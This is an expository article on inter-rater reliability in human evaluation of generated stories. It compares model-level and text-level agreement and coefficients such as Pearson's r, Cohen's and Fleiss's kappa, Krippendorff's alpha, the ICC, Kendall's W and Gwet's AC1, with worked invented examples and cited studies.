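# Inter-rater reliability in human evaluation of generated text: agreement on model rankings and agreement on single texts and criteria

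## How generated stories are rated, and the two kinds of agreement

Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which people who judge the same things independently reach the same judgements. It matters when two clinicians assess one patient or two examiners mark one essay. It also matters in research on language models, because much of what these models write has no correct answer to check it against. To find out which of several models writes the better stories, researchers ask people to read and score the stories, and the scores are more useful if other readers would have given similar ones.

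Readers can agree about which model writes best on average, or about how good a particular story is. Agreement about models is usually higher, sometimes by a wide margin, and readers in a study can largely agree about the models while disagreeing about nearly every story.

### From prompts to scores

A typical study starts with a list of prompts, each a sentence or two that sets up a story. Every model writes one story per prompt. Several raters read the stories, usually without knowing which model wrote which, and score each from 1 to 5 on several criteria.

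Chhun, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics*, built a collection of this kind called HANNA, which several later studies reuse. They took 96 prompts and collected a story for each from ten automatic systems and one human writer, 1,056 stories in all. Three workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, scored each story on six criteria:

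- relevance: how well the story matches its prompt
- coherence: how much it makes sense
- empathy: how well the reader understood the characters' emotions
- surprise: how unexpected the ending was
- engagement: how far the reader got involved
- complexity: how elaborate the story is

The researchers discarded judgements that took under 30 seconds and asked each worker to name the story's first character, to check that they had read it. Raters still disagreed. For example, a human-written story about an exterminator who, in the afterlife, must fight every animal he ever killed received coherence scores of 5, 2 and 4 from its three raters.

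Other studies vary the raters, the stories or the scale. *EvolvR* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) kept HANNA's six criteria and its scale but hired four professional screenwriters to compare four versions of one small language model. In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), four assessors with a background in narrative analysis divided up 36 stories, from 12 prompts and three systems, so that two of them read each story. The paper used a scale from 0 to 100 for a second set of 14-chapter stories. In *Constrained Semantic Decompression in LLMs through Persian Proverb-Conditioned Story Generation* (2026), three graduate students rated 80 stories, half written by people and half by GPT-4.1.

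Whatever the details, the result is an array of scores with four indices. Write $x_{mpkc}$ for the score that rater $k$ gives, on criterion $c$, to the story that model $m$ wrote for prompt $p$. With $M$ models, $P$ prompts, $K$ raters and $C$ criteria, a full array holds $M \times P \times K \times C$ scores. HANNA has 11 × 96 × 3 × 6 = 19,008, counting the human writers as an eleventh model. A bar and a dot stand for an average over one index, so that

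$$\bar{x}_{m\cdot kc} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} x_{mpkc}$$

is the average that rater $k$ gives to model $m$ on criterion $c$, over all the prompts.

Rating data often have gaps because not every rater reads every story. In HANNA, every story has three scores, but they come from whichever three workers took the job (three workers supplied more than 78% of all readings). These gaps make agreement harder to measure, since two raters' scores can be compared only on stories that both of them read.

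### Two raters, three models, four prompts

Raters can show one kind of agreement without the other. In an invented example, two raters score stories by models A, B and C on one criterion, such as engagement.

| | Rater 1: A | Rater 1: B | Rater 1: C | Rater 2: A | Rater 2: B | Rater 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Prompt 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Prompt 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
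| Prompt 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Average** | **3.75** | **3.00** | **2.25** | **3.50** | **3.25** | **2.25** |

In the bottom row, both raters rank A first, B second and C last. This is model-level agreement, which some authors call macro agreement. It is the extent to which raters agree on the models' average scores or ranking.

The raters agree less in the rows above. They give different scores to eight of the twelve stories, and on three of the four prompts they disagree about which story is best. On prompt 3, rater 1's favourite is the story rater 2 likes least. Text-level agreement, or micro agreement, is how far raters agree on the scores of single texts like these, usually one criterion at a time. It looks poor here, though how poor depends on the method used to calculate it.

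### Turning agreement into a number

The usual measure of agreement is Pearson's correlation, $r$, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two lists of scores follow a straight line. It has limits, but the choice of which lists to compare matters more.

Chhun and colleagues give two formulas, which work for any two sources of scores, whether people or programs. Here they are for two raters, $k$ and $l$, on one criterion. The system-level correlation averages first and correlates afterwards:

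$$r_{\text{system}} = r\Big[(\bar{x}_{1\cdot kc},\dots,\bar{x}_{M\cdot kc}),\ (\bar{x}_{1\cdot lc},\dots,\bar{x}_{M\cdot lc})\Big]$$

In the example this means correlating (3.75, 3.00, 2.25) with (3.50, 3.25, 2.25), and the answer is 0.94.

The story-level correlation does things in the opposite order. It correlates the raters' scores across the models within each prompt, and then averages the results over the prompts:

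$$r_{\text{story}} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} r\Big[(x_{1pkc},\dots,x_{Mpkc}),\ (x_{1plc},\dots,x_{Mplc})\Big]$$

For the four prompts in the table the correlations are 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 1. Their average is 0.125.

A third common practice is to pool all $M \times P$ texts and compute a single correlation between rater 1's scores and rater 2's. On the invented scores, this correlation is 0.65.

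The pooled correlation of 0.65 is much higher than the within-prompt 0.125 because both raters scored the stories from prompts 1 and 2 higher than those from prompts 3 and 4. Each gave the first two prompts an average of 4 and the last two an average of 2. Pooling counts this as agreement, while the within-prompt calculation never compares stories across prompts. If a third rater read only the prompts and gave every story a 4 on the first two and a 2 on the others, the pooled correlation of these scores with either original rater's would be 0.77, which is higher than the 0.65 between the two raters who read the stories.

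*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) reports a very similar case in real data. The paper examined automatic metrics for machine translation, which are programs that score translations in place of a person. One of its test programs used only the source sentence as input, so it gave every translation of a sentence the same score. For English-to-German translation, its correlation with human scores was 0.000 within single source texts, but its pooled correlation was 0.262. The pooled figure ranked it 13th of 26 metrics, well ahead of BLEU, a standard metric based on word overlap, at 0.149.

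*Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel, 2024), a follow-up to HANNA, replaces the within-prompt correlation with the pooled one because translations of one sentence should look alike, whereas two stories from one prompt need not. This is a fair reason to doubt that stories sharing a prompt form a natural group, but differences between easy and hard prompts can still raise the pooled correlation.

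Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) offer another argument for pooling in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*. Using 32 automatic metrics and six collections of human scores, including HANNA, they found that pooled Pearson correlations distinguished between metrics most sharply and ranked them most stably when the data were split in half. These properties are useful, but they don't establish that pooled correlations measure judgement of the writing rather than of the prompts.

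The scores can also be correlated across prompts within each model, and the correlations then averaged over the models. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) lists this method with the within-prompt and pooled versions as the three ways to compute a text-level correlation in translation research. Below are the results of all the calculations on the same 24 invented scores.

| Calculation | Result | Names in use |
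|---|---|---|
| Average each model's scores, then correlate | 0.94 | system-level |
| Correlate within each prompt, then average | 0.125 | story-level, input-level, segment-wise, group-by-item |
| Correlate within each model, then average | 0.81 | item-level, group-by-system |
| Correlate all texts at once | 0.65 | overall, global, no-grouping, segment-level |

Papers use similar names for different calculations. Gao and colleagues use "item-level" for correlations computed within each system, while Deutsch and colleagues use "group-by-item" for correlations computed within each source text. "Segment-level" often refers to any text-level figure, but *MetaMetrics* (2024) uses it only for the pooled correlation.

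Authors often don't say which calculation they used. Gao and colleagues complain that some studies don't describe their correlation clearly, especially the grouping. Gao's team ranked the metrics on a collection of news summaries using twelve correlation measures. No two measures produced the same ranking, and changing the grouping affected the order most. Wang and colleagues report a "micro level" Pearson correlation for each pair of screenwriters on each criterion, but don't say whether they pooled the stories. For the two invented raters, the correlation could be 0.125 or 0.81, depending on whether the stories were pooled.

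Ties can also make a correlation impossible to compute. Suppose rater 2 had given all three stories on prompt 4 a score of 2. Identical scores have no variation, so calculating their correlation with any other scores would mean dividing by zero. The usual practice, as Deutsch and colleagues note, is to drop such a group from the average. The story-level figure would then fall from 0.125 to −0.17, because the one prompt on which the raters had agreed perfectly would be gone. Dropping groups can also raise the average. When Deutsch and colleagues rounded one metric's scores into a few coarse buckets, hard cases became ties and were dropped, and the metric's average rank correlation with human scores rose sharply. With three or four models and a five-point scale, ties within a prompt are not unusual.

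### What it means to agree

High agreement, however it is computed, is evidence of reliability, meaning that other raters or a repeat of the study would produce much the same scores. If a second panel read the stories next month and again put A ahead of B and B ahead of C, the ranking would be reliable. Each quantity has its own reliability, so the ranking of the models can be reliable even when the score of any one story is not.

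Scores are valid if they measure the quality they are meant to measure, and reliable scores can still be invalid. Suppose two raters both unknowingly give longer stories higher marks for coherence. Their scores will agree closely but will measure length instead of coherence. No agreement statistic can detect this bias, because all the raters share it.

Raters can also agree on the order of texts without agreeing on the scores. If one rater gives three stories 5, 4 and 3 and another gives them 4, 3 and 2, they show perfect consistency because they put the stories in the same order, but no absolute agreement, which requires the same scores. According to *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, a researcher who wants the most attractive faces from a set needs only consistency, but one who wants every face above a fixed score needs absolute agreement.

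To build training material for one of their comparison models, Wang and colleagues kept only the HANNA stories with an average rating above 3.5. That cut-off would keep two stories using the first rater's scores from the example just described, but only one using the second's. Pearson's $r$ between the two raters is exactly 1, so the correlation does not reveal this difference.

Terminology is inconsistent here too. *Evaluating implementation of the Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) guidelines*, a plan for rating the policies of academic journals, uses "reliability" to mean consistency and "agreement" to mean that raters give essentially the same scores. Under those definitions, ratings can have high reliability and low agreement, but the reverse is rare.

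### Choosing a model, training an evaluator

Someone who wants to pick the best model needs only each model's average score. For machine translation, *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) defines the target as the expected difference between two systems' human scores. The simplest estimate is the mean difference over the texts that people have rated. An odd score for one text matters little if other odd scores offset it.

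Doubtful ratings matter more when training an evaluator than when ranking models. An evaluator is a program, now usually a language model, that learns from human scores to score new texts. It learns from one text or one pair at a time. For *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), screenwriters picked the better story in each of 500 pairs, and the researchers counted how often their evaluator made the same pick. The screenwriters' choices were not averaged over prompts, which would have reduced the effect of a doubtful one. Chhun and colleagues use the system-level correlation to judge whether a measure is fit for comparing systems, and the story-level correlation to judge whether it is fit to serve as a reward in training.

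A measure can agree well with human rankings of systems but poorly with human scores of single texts. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) reports that BLEU's correlation with human scores was above 0.9 for whole systems translating into English, and below 0.5 for single segments. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) reports a similar gap for language models used as raters, which match human rankings of story-writing systems well but match human scores of individual stories only moderately or weakly. These figures compare programs with people, but the same arithmetic applies to agreement between people.

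The EvolvR project uses scores for single stories. Wang and colleagues trained an evaluator on HANNA's human scores, then used its output to train a model that writes stories. The writing model produces a group of candidate stories for each prompt, the evaluator's scores determine a reward for each story, and the training procedure subtracts the group's average reward. Anything that raises all the rewards for a prompt equally therefore cancels out, leaving only the comparison among stories on the same prompt. The two invented raters' agreement on that comparison was only 0.125. Both would choose model A, but their scores would train an evaluator toward opposite preferences on two of the four prompts.

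## Agreement coefficients, and what Pearson's correlation leaves out

Pearson's $r$ for the two invented raters ranged from 0.125 to 0.94, depending on which scores were used to calculate it. The choice of formula matters just as much. Suppose rater A gives four stories 1, 2, 3 and 4, and rater B gives the same stories 2, 3, 4 and 5. They never give a story the same score, yet Pearson's $r$ between them is 1, the highest possible value, while two other common coefficients are negative.

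These results are all correct, and they differ because the coefficients count different things as disagreement. A number like 0.6 therefore means little until the reader knows which coefficient it is. In the formulas below, $x_{ik}$ is the score that rater $k$ gives text $i$ on one criterion, with $N$ texts and $K$ raters.

### Exact matches, and matches by luck

Percent agreement is the share of texts that get the same score from both raters:

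$$p_o = \frac{\text{number of texts with } x_{iA} = x_{iB}}{N}$$

For A and B it is 0. Some studies also accept scores within one point of each other, and by that rule A and B always agree. But two people who picked scores from 1 to 5 at random would meet this looser standard 52% of the time.

Exact matches happen by luck too, especially when both raters favour the same score. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard form:

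$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_v p_{Av}\, p_{Bv}$$

Here $p_{Av}$ is the share of texts to which rater A gives the score $v$. The baseline $p_e$ is how often the raters would match if each used every score as often as they do now but assigned the scores to texts at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than the baseline. A and B both give each of the scores 2, 3 and 4 a quarter of the time, so $p_e$ is 3 × 1/16, or 0.19, and kappa is −0.23.

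Nobody observes this "chance" agreement. As *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out, the baseline follows from a model of how raters would assign labels if they were not agreeing, and other models are possible. Fleiss's kappa, for any fixed number of ratings per text, uses one set of habits for everybody:

$$\kappa_F = \frac{\bar{P} - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad \bar{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sum_v \frac{n_{iv}(n_{iv}-1)}{K(K-1)}, \qquad P_e = \sum_v p_v^2$$

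where $n_{iv}$ is the number of raters who gave text $i$ the score $v$, and $p_v$ is the share of all scores equal to $v$. $\bar{P}$ is simply the share of rater pairs that match. For A and B, Fleiss's kappa is −0.28. Cohen's is a little higher because A never gives a 5 and B never gives a 1, which makes lucky matches rarer and the baseline easier to beat.

### Near misses

Both kappas treat a 4 against a 5 exactly like a 1 against a 5. That makes sense for categories without an order, but it wastes information on a rating scale. Weighted kappa compares the average size of the observed disagreements with the average size expected by chance:

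$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{u,v} w_{uv}\, o_{uv}}{\sum_{u,v} w_{uv}\, p_{Au}\, p_{Bv}}$$

The term $o_{uv}$ is the share of texts to which A gave $u$ and B gave $v$. A two-point gap counts twice as much as a one-point gap with linear weights, $w_{uv} = |u - v|$, and four times as much with quadratic weights, $w_{uv} = (u-v)^2$.

A and B are always one point apart. If their scores were paired at random, the average gap would be 1.5 points and the average squared gap would be 3.5. Linear kappa is therefore 1 − 1/1.5 = 0.33, and quadratic kappa is 1 − 1/3.5 = 0.71, even though the raters never give the same score.

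Quadratic kappa penalizes small disagreements lightly, which is sometimes appropriate. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), raters scored models on how easy they are to obtain and run. Every disagreement was between levels 2 and 3, and quadratic kappa was 0.912, well above the unweighted figure. The raters differed over where to draw the line between those two levels, and they resolved this through discussion.

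Krippendorff's alpha, named after Klaus Krippendorff, who developed it for content analysis, also works with disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average distance between scores that different raters gave to the same text. $D_e$ is the average distance between any two scores in the whole table, whoever gave them and to whatever text. If $K_i$ raters scored text $i$, and $n$ is the number of scores on texts with at least two,

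$$D_o = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{1}{K_i-1}\sum_{k \neq l} \delta(x_{ik}, x_{il}), \qquad D_e = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{\text{all pairs}} \delta(x, x')$$

The researcher chooses the distance $\delta$. For A and B, alpha is 0.71 with squared differences and −0.12 when any mismatch counts as 1, so a reported alpha is incomplete without its distance function.

Unlike Cohen's kappa, alpha tolerates gaps in the data and any number of raters, both of which are common in story studies. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) sets out rules for choosing a coefficient and restricts Cohen's kappa to designs in which the same two raters score every item. For three judges scoring on a scale from 1 to 5, it prescribes alpha with an ordinal distance, and it describes using Cohen's kappa for such designs as a common error that produces no warning.

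### Shares of variance

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, starts from a model of where scores come from:

$$x_{ik} = \mu + t_i + s_k + e_{ik}$$

The overall average is $\mu$, $t_i$ is how far text $i$ is above or below it, $s_k$ is how lenient or severe rater $k$ is, and $e_{ik}$ is everything else, including a rater's liking for a particular story. These last three terms have variances $\sigma_t^2$, $\sigma_s^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$. The ICC is the share of the variance that comes from the texts, and it has several versions.

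| | One rater | Average of $K$ raters |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistency** | $\dfrac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2}$ | $\dfrac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2/K}$ |
| **Absolute agreement** | $\dfrac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_s^2+\sigma_e^2}$ | $\dfrac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2+(\sigma_s^2+\sigma_e^2)/K}$ |

For A and B, the estimated variances are 1.67 for the texts, 0.5 for rater severity and 0 for the residual. Consistency is 1, and absolute agreement is 1.67/2.17 = 0.77 for one rater and 0.87 for the average of the two.

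There is also a one-way version for studies in which each text has its own set of raters. It cannot separate severity from other error. For A and B, it gives 0.74.

The choice of column, single rater or average, matters as much as the choice of row. If a paper reports a consistency ICC of 0.67 from three raters, one person's scores are fairly dependable if that figure is for a single rater, but if it is for the average of all three, the single-rater ICC is only 0.40.

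Lin's concordance coefficient, for two raters, is easiest to understand beside Pearson's $r$. Write $s_A$ and $s_B$ for the standard deviations of the raters' scores, and $s_{AB}$ for their covariance:

$$r = \frac{s_{AB}}{s_A s_B}, \qquad \rho_c = \frac{2 s_{AB}}{s_A^2 + s_B^2 + (\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B)^2}$$

Unlike the denominator of Pearson's correlation, Lin's grows when the raters' averages or spreads differ. For A and B, $\rho_c$ is 2.5/3.5, or 0.71. Quadratic kappa has the same value because the two formulas are algebraically identical when the variances are divided by $N$. Dividing by $N-1$ gives 0.77, which is the absolute-agreement ICC. Lin's coefficient, quadratic kappa and the absolute-agreement ICC are therefore nearly the same quantity.

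### Rank orders

Kendall's $W$ discards the scores and keeps each rater's ranking of the texts. Let $R_i$ be the sum of the ranks that text $i$ receives:

$$W = \frac{12 \sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})^2}{K^2 (N^3 - N)}$$

If all raters rank the texts the same way, the rank sums are as spread out as possible and $W$ is 1. A and B produce the same ranking, so their $W$ is 1. Tied scores need a correction.

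$W$ runs from 0 to 1, but a value of 0 means something different than it does for the other coefficients. When two raters' rankings are unrelated, $W$ averages 0.5. It is 0 only if one ranking is the reverse of the other.

| Coefficient | A and B | What counts as disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Fleiss's kappa | −0.28 | any difference, against pooled habits |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 | any difference, against each rater's habits |
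| Percent agreement | 0 | any difference |
| Linear kappa | 0.33 | the size of the gap |
| Quadratic kappa | 0.71 | the squared gap |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared distance | 0.71 | the squared gap |
| Lin's concordance | 0.71 | the squared gap |
| ICC, absolute, one rater | 0.77 | severity and leftover error |
| ICC, absolute, average of two | 0.87 | the same, halved by averaging |
| ICC, consistency | 1 | leftover error only |
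| Kendall's $W$ | 1 | differences in rank |
| Pearson's $r$ | 1 | departures from a straight line |

### What Pearson's r leaves out

Pearson's $r$ is unaffected by differences in rater severity, such as B scoring a full point higher than A. When both raters read every text, this difference has little effect on the ranking of models. When they divide the texts between them, it can determine the ranking. If A read only one model's stories and B only another's, the second model would gain a point just from having the more lenient rater. Studies can correct for severity, but a correlation of 1 does not show that they need to.

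Pearson's $r$ ignores differences in how harshly raters score only if each list of scores comes from one person. In HANNA, the "first rater" changes from story to story, so these differences add scatter to the scores and lower the correlation.

Suppose one rater scores three stories 1, 3 and 5, and another scores them 2, 3 and 4. Both raters average 3 and $r$ is 1, but the first rater's scores are spread twice as widely. This difference in spread lowers Lin's coefficient to 0.80. It also lowers the consistency ICC to 0.80, although a constant shift between raters would not affect that coefficient. The difference matters when the scores are averaged, because the rater with the wider spread has more influence on the ranking. If the second rater instead gave 4, 3 and 2, the averages would be 2.5, 3 and 3.5, which is still the first rater's order.

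**The spread of quality.** Suppose two raters are equally precise and any severity is constant. Then the expected correlation between their scores is

$$r = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

If each rater's error variance is 0.5 and the true quality of the stories also has a variance of 0.5, $r$ is 0.5. If the same raters, working just as carefully, score stories closer in quality, with a true variance of 0.125, $r$ falls to 0.2. The typical gap between their scores (the standard deviation of the difference) is one point in both cases.

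A low $r$ can result from careless raters or from texts that differ little on the criterion, and $r$ alone isn't enough to tell which. The ICC, alpha and kappa also depend on how much the texts vary, so it is risky to compare coefficients between studies, or between criteria on which the stories vary by different amounts. It helps to also report how far apart the raters' scores are, in scale points.

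Coefficients that rely on variance are undefined when the ratings don't vary, even if the annotators agree perfectly. This happened in *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), where two annotators gave scores from 1 to 5 to the output of a system that extracts the reasoning from court judgments. On one criterion, both gave every item a 5.

A single extreme point can greatly raise Pearson's correlation. Suppose two raters give four models average scores of 3, 3, 4, 4 and 3, 4, 3, 4. The correlation is 0. If a fifth model produces gibberish and both raters give it a 1, $r$ rises to 0.83. The raters agree that gibberish is bad, but their scores for the other four models are still uncorrelated. Using ranks reduces the effect but doesn't remove it, since the rank correlation across all five models is 0.56.

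This problem arose in research on translation metrics. Kaitchup's *12 Critical Flaws of BLEU* describes a 2020 paper by Mathur and colleagues, who found that some of the strong correlations between BLEU and human judgement were partly due to outlier systems that were very easy to tell apart from the others. Studies of generated stories also often include a weak baseline, which can account for most of a model-level correlation when there are only four or five models.

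**Pooling.** The pooled correlation of 0.65 in the earlier example owed a good deal to differences between prompts. Differences between models work the same way. Suppose 25% of the variance in each rater's scores lies between models, and the raters agree fully about which models are better. Within each model's stories, they agree on nothing. The only thing their scores share is the model part, so

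$$r = \frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.75} = 0.25$$

Two raters can therefore have a pooled $r$ of 0.25 even if the correlation within each model is 0, meaning they don't agree at all on which of a model's stories are better. Their average scores over enough stories would still rank the models in the same order.

### The case for reporting correlation anyway

Methodologists have long advised against using correlation to measure reliability. Krippendorff objects that it measures whether one rater's scores are a linear function of the other's, when the question is whether the scores are equal. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019) argue in *Agreement is overrated* that this advice is too strict for generated language.

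They first surveyed 135 papers with human evaluations, published between 2008 and 2018 at specialist conferences on language generation. Only 24, or 18%, reported any agreement figure, and nine of those used a coefficient that did not suit the data, such as Fleiss's kappa on interval scores. The values were mostly low, averaging 0.40 for Cohen's kappa, 0.53 for Fleiss's and 0.62 for Krippendorff's alpha. Krippendorff's rule is to discard data below 0.67, which would exclude most of the evaluations.

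Amidei and colleagues think this would discard good data. People bring different backgrounds and expectations to a text, and two judges can hold different but equally valid opinions of its fluency. In a pilot study, the team repeatedly revised its guidelines but never eliminated the judges' differences. The differences had a pattern, though, because some judges were stricter than others. Amidei and colleagues therefore propose checking whether one judge's scores can predict another's, and reporting a correlation together with an agreement coefficient.

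Their best example is Flickr-8k, a collection in which three experts rated 5,822 image descriptions from 1 to 4. Fleiss's kappa was 0.52, which is too low by Krippendorff's rule, but the correlation was 0.98. When the experts disagreed, the second gave systematically higher scores than the first, and the third gave higher scores than the second. Kappa counts every such difference as disagreement, even though the experts almost never ranked two descriptions in opposite orders.

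The particular correlation they used flatters the data, however. Goodman and Kruskal's gamma takes all pairs of texts, counts those that both raters put in the same order ($C$) and in opposite orders ($D$), and ignores every pair that either rater tied:

$$\gamma = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

On short scales, most pairs of items are tied. Suppose two raters answer a yes-or-no question about the fluency of ten sentences. The first says yes to nine and the second to five, and the second also rejects the one sentence that the first rejected. Gamma is 1 because no untied pair is in the wrong order, but Pearson's $r$ is 0.33 and Cohen's kappa is 0.2. Amidei and colleagues acknowledge that gamma tends to be higher than other correlations. The most striking result of their ten-item pilot, a perfect gamma for native speakers on fluency with a kappa below 0.4, also came from a yes-or-no scale.

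One judge's ratings can also predict another's when the two disagree. In a third collection, of computer-generated questions, one pair of judges had a gamma of exactly −1 on one criterion, which means their ratings ran in opposite directions.

Still, the argument holds if the same raters read all the texts being compared, the result depends only on order (as in choosing the best of several models), and the disagreement really is a matter of strictness. A low kappa with a high correlation is then a good sign, and seeing this requires both figures. The argument fails if the study uses a cut-off, as the EvolvR project did when it kept HANNA stories rated above 3.5, or if raters split the texts among them.

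Correlation also doesn't account for the kind of variability that Amidei and colleagues begin with. It can stay high when two readers differ only in strictness. But if one loves a story's ambiguity and the other finds it confusing, they will rank stories differently, and both their correlation and their kappa will be low. No coefficient can show whether honest differences of opinion make data unreliable.

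### High agreement with a low kappa

Kappa can also be close to zero when raters give the same answer nearly every time. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?*, two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one item, and kappa was 0.00. If one rater gives all 14 models the same score and the other gives that score to 13, then $p_o$ is 13/14. The baseline is also 13/14, so kappa is 0. On another item the raters agreed on all 14 models, and the reported kappa was again 0.00. When both raters give every model the same score, the formula is 0/0, and *Whose Safety?* (2026), a survey of AI safety papers, calls kappa undefined for such labels.

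If one label dominates, the expected chance agreement is high, which leaves little room for observed agreement to exceed it. A handful of disagreements can then take kappa to zero or below. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, after a 1990 paper by Feinstein and Cicchetti.

A study of generated stories shows both the paradox and how easy it is to see the paradox where it is absent. In *Stitching random text fragments into long-form narratives*, Pham, Russell and colleagues (2025) had language models build "Frankentexts", stories made mostly of passages copied word for word from human books. Three annotators read 30 of them and answered yes or no to whether each story was relevant to its prompt, whether it was coherent, and whether a human rather than an AI wrote it.

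Pham and colleagues report raw agreement of 0.67 to 0.97, among the annotators and between the annotators and a language model, alongside low values of Fleiss's kappa and Pearson's $r$. They attribute the low values to skewed labels. But their raw figure for the annotators is the share of labels that match the majority on each story. With three annotators and two possible answers, at least two always agree, so this share cannot fall below 0.67 even if the annotators disagree on every story.

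The share of pairs that match is a fairer measure, and it can be calculated from the published numbers. In the table below, the kappas are from Pham and colleagues, and the other columns are calculated from their results.

| | Share matching the majority | Pairs that match | Kappa's baseline | Fleiss's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.81 |
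| Coherence | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| Human or AI | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.52 | −0.08 | 0.03 |

The last column is a coefficient that the statistician Kilem Gwet designed for skewed data. It has the same form as kappa but a different baseline. With $q$ possible labels,

$$p_e^{\text{AC1}} = \frac{1}{q-1}\sum_v p_v (1 - p_v)$$

With two labels, the chance-agreement baselines of AC1 and Fleiss's kappa always add up to 1. As one label's share of the ratings approaches 100%, kappa's baseline approaches 1 and AC1's approaches 0.

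Relevance is a case of the paradox. The annotators said yes in 91% of their readings, so two answers drawn at random would match 84% of the time, which is how often pairs actually matched. Authorship does not show the paradox, because the answers were not very skewed, at 61 to 39, and only 49% of pairs matched. The annotators were unanimous on just seven of the 30 stories. AC1 is as low as kappa for authorship because the annotators did not agree. Coherence falls between the two, with some skew and a lot of disagreement.

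Even on relevance, the kappa of 0.04 is informative. The published figures fit a single pattern: 23 stories that all three annotators accepted, six that one rejected, and one that two rejected. The annotators agreed that nearly every story was relevant, but not on which ones were the exceptions. A researcher can rely on the 0.84 or the AC1 of 0.81 to judge whether the method usually produces relevant stories, but the kappa is a better guide for filtering out the irrelevant ones.

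This is a reason to be cautious about replacing kappa with AC1, as several recent papers have done. *Multi-Label Agreement* cites simulations by Konstantinidis and colleagues, who found that AC1 varied less from sample to sample than several kappas did and recommend it for small, skewed samples. AC1 is therefore a steadier estimate, but it measures something slightly different from kappa.

Other indices are higher simply because scores are bunched together. Alam, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge*, had pairs of annotators rate 8,617 generated texts from 1 to 5, and report an agreement index, $r_{wg}$, of 0.84, which they call high. The index compares the variance among the raters with the largest variance possible, which occurs when half the scores are 1 and half are 5. The average score in their data was 4.33, which leaves little room for large gaps between raters.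 If two raters each tossed a coin to choose between 4 and 5 for every text, their $r_{wg}$ would be above 0.9 and their kappa would be about 0.

### Two coefficients for one set of ratings

*A Universal Avoidance Method for Diverse Multi-branch Generation* (Park, Jhang and Jung, 2026) describes a technique that makes a model's answers to the same prompt less alike. Five students rated the output from 1 to 5 on diversity, fluency, creativity and coherence. The paper reports a Kendall's $W$ of 0.61, "suggesting moderate to substantial agreement", and a one-way, single-rater ICC of 0.49, which it calls moderate.

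It looks as though the students agreed better on order than on scores. But $W$ has its own zero. It is related to the average rank correlation $\bar{\rho}$ between pairs of raters by

$$\bar{\rho} = \frac{K W - 1}{K - 1}$$

Five people ranking at random would have an average $W$ of 0.2. With five raters, a $W$ of 0.61 corresponds to an average correlation of (3.05 − 1)/4 = 0.51, practically the same as the one-way ICC of 0.49. Since the ICC counts severity as error and $W$ does not, the small difference suggests that severity was not much of a problem.

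Park and colleagues could have reported a third number, the ICC for the average of five raters. If a single rater's ICC is 0.49, the ICC for the average is 5 × 0.49 / (1 + 4 × 0.49) = 0.83. A paper that reported only this figure would give the impression of excellent agreement, even though the students and scores were the same.

### The Landis and Koch labels

Words like "moderate" and "substantial" usually come from a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977 for agreement on categories:

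| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| below 0 | poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | almost perfect |

Landis and Koch based the boundaries on personal opinion and gave no evidence for them. The scale is still standard nearly fifty years later, and *Whose Safety?* called it "the usual scale" in November 2026. Other scales are stricter in places but have no better basis. Krippendorff accepts data with agreement of at least 0.8 and allows tentative conclusions from 0.67. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls values above 0.6 generally acceptable. The experts' kappa of 0.52 on Flickr-8k counts as "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale, but is low enough to discard the data by Krippendorff's standard.

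These labels can mislead because kappa depends on more than how good the raters are. Bakeman and colleagues calculated that two raters who each choose the right category 85% of the time have a kappa of 0.49 with two equally common categories and 0.69 with ten. Their agreement goes from "moderate" to "substantial" although they are no more accurate. At the same accuracy, kappa is lower when some categories are much more common than others.

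Weighting can shift the label further. The two invented raters from the earlier table have slight agreement by Cohen's kappa (0.14), moderate agreement by linearly weighted kappa (0.42) and substantial agreement by quadratically weighted kappa (0.65).

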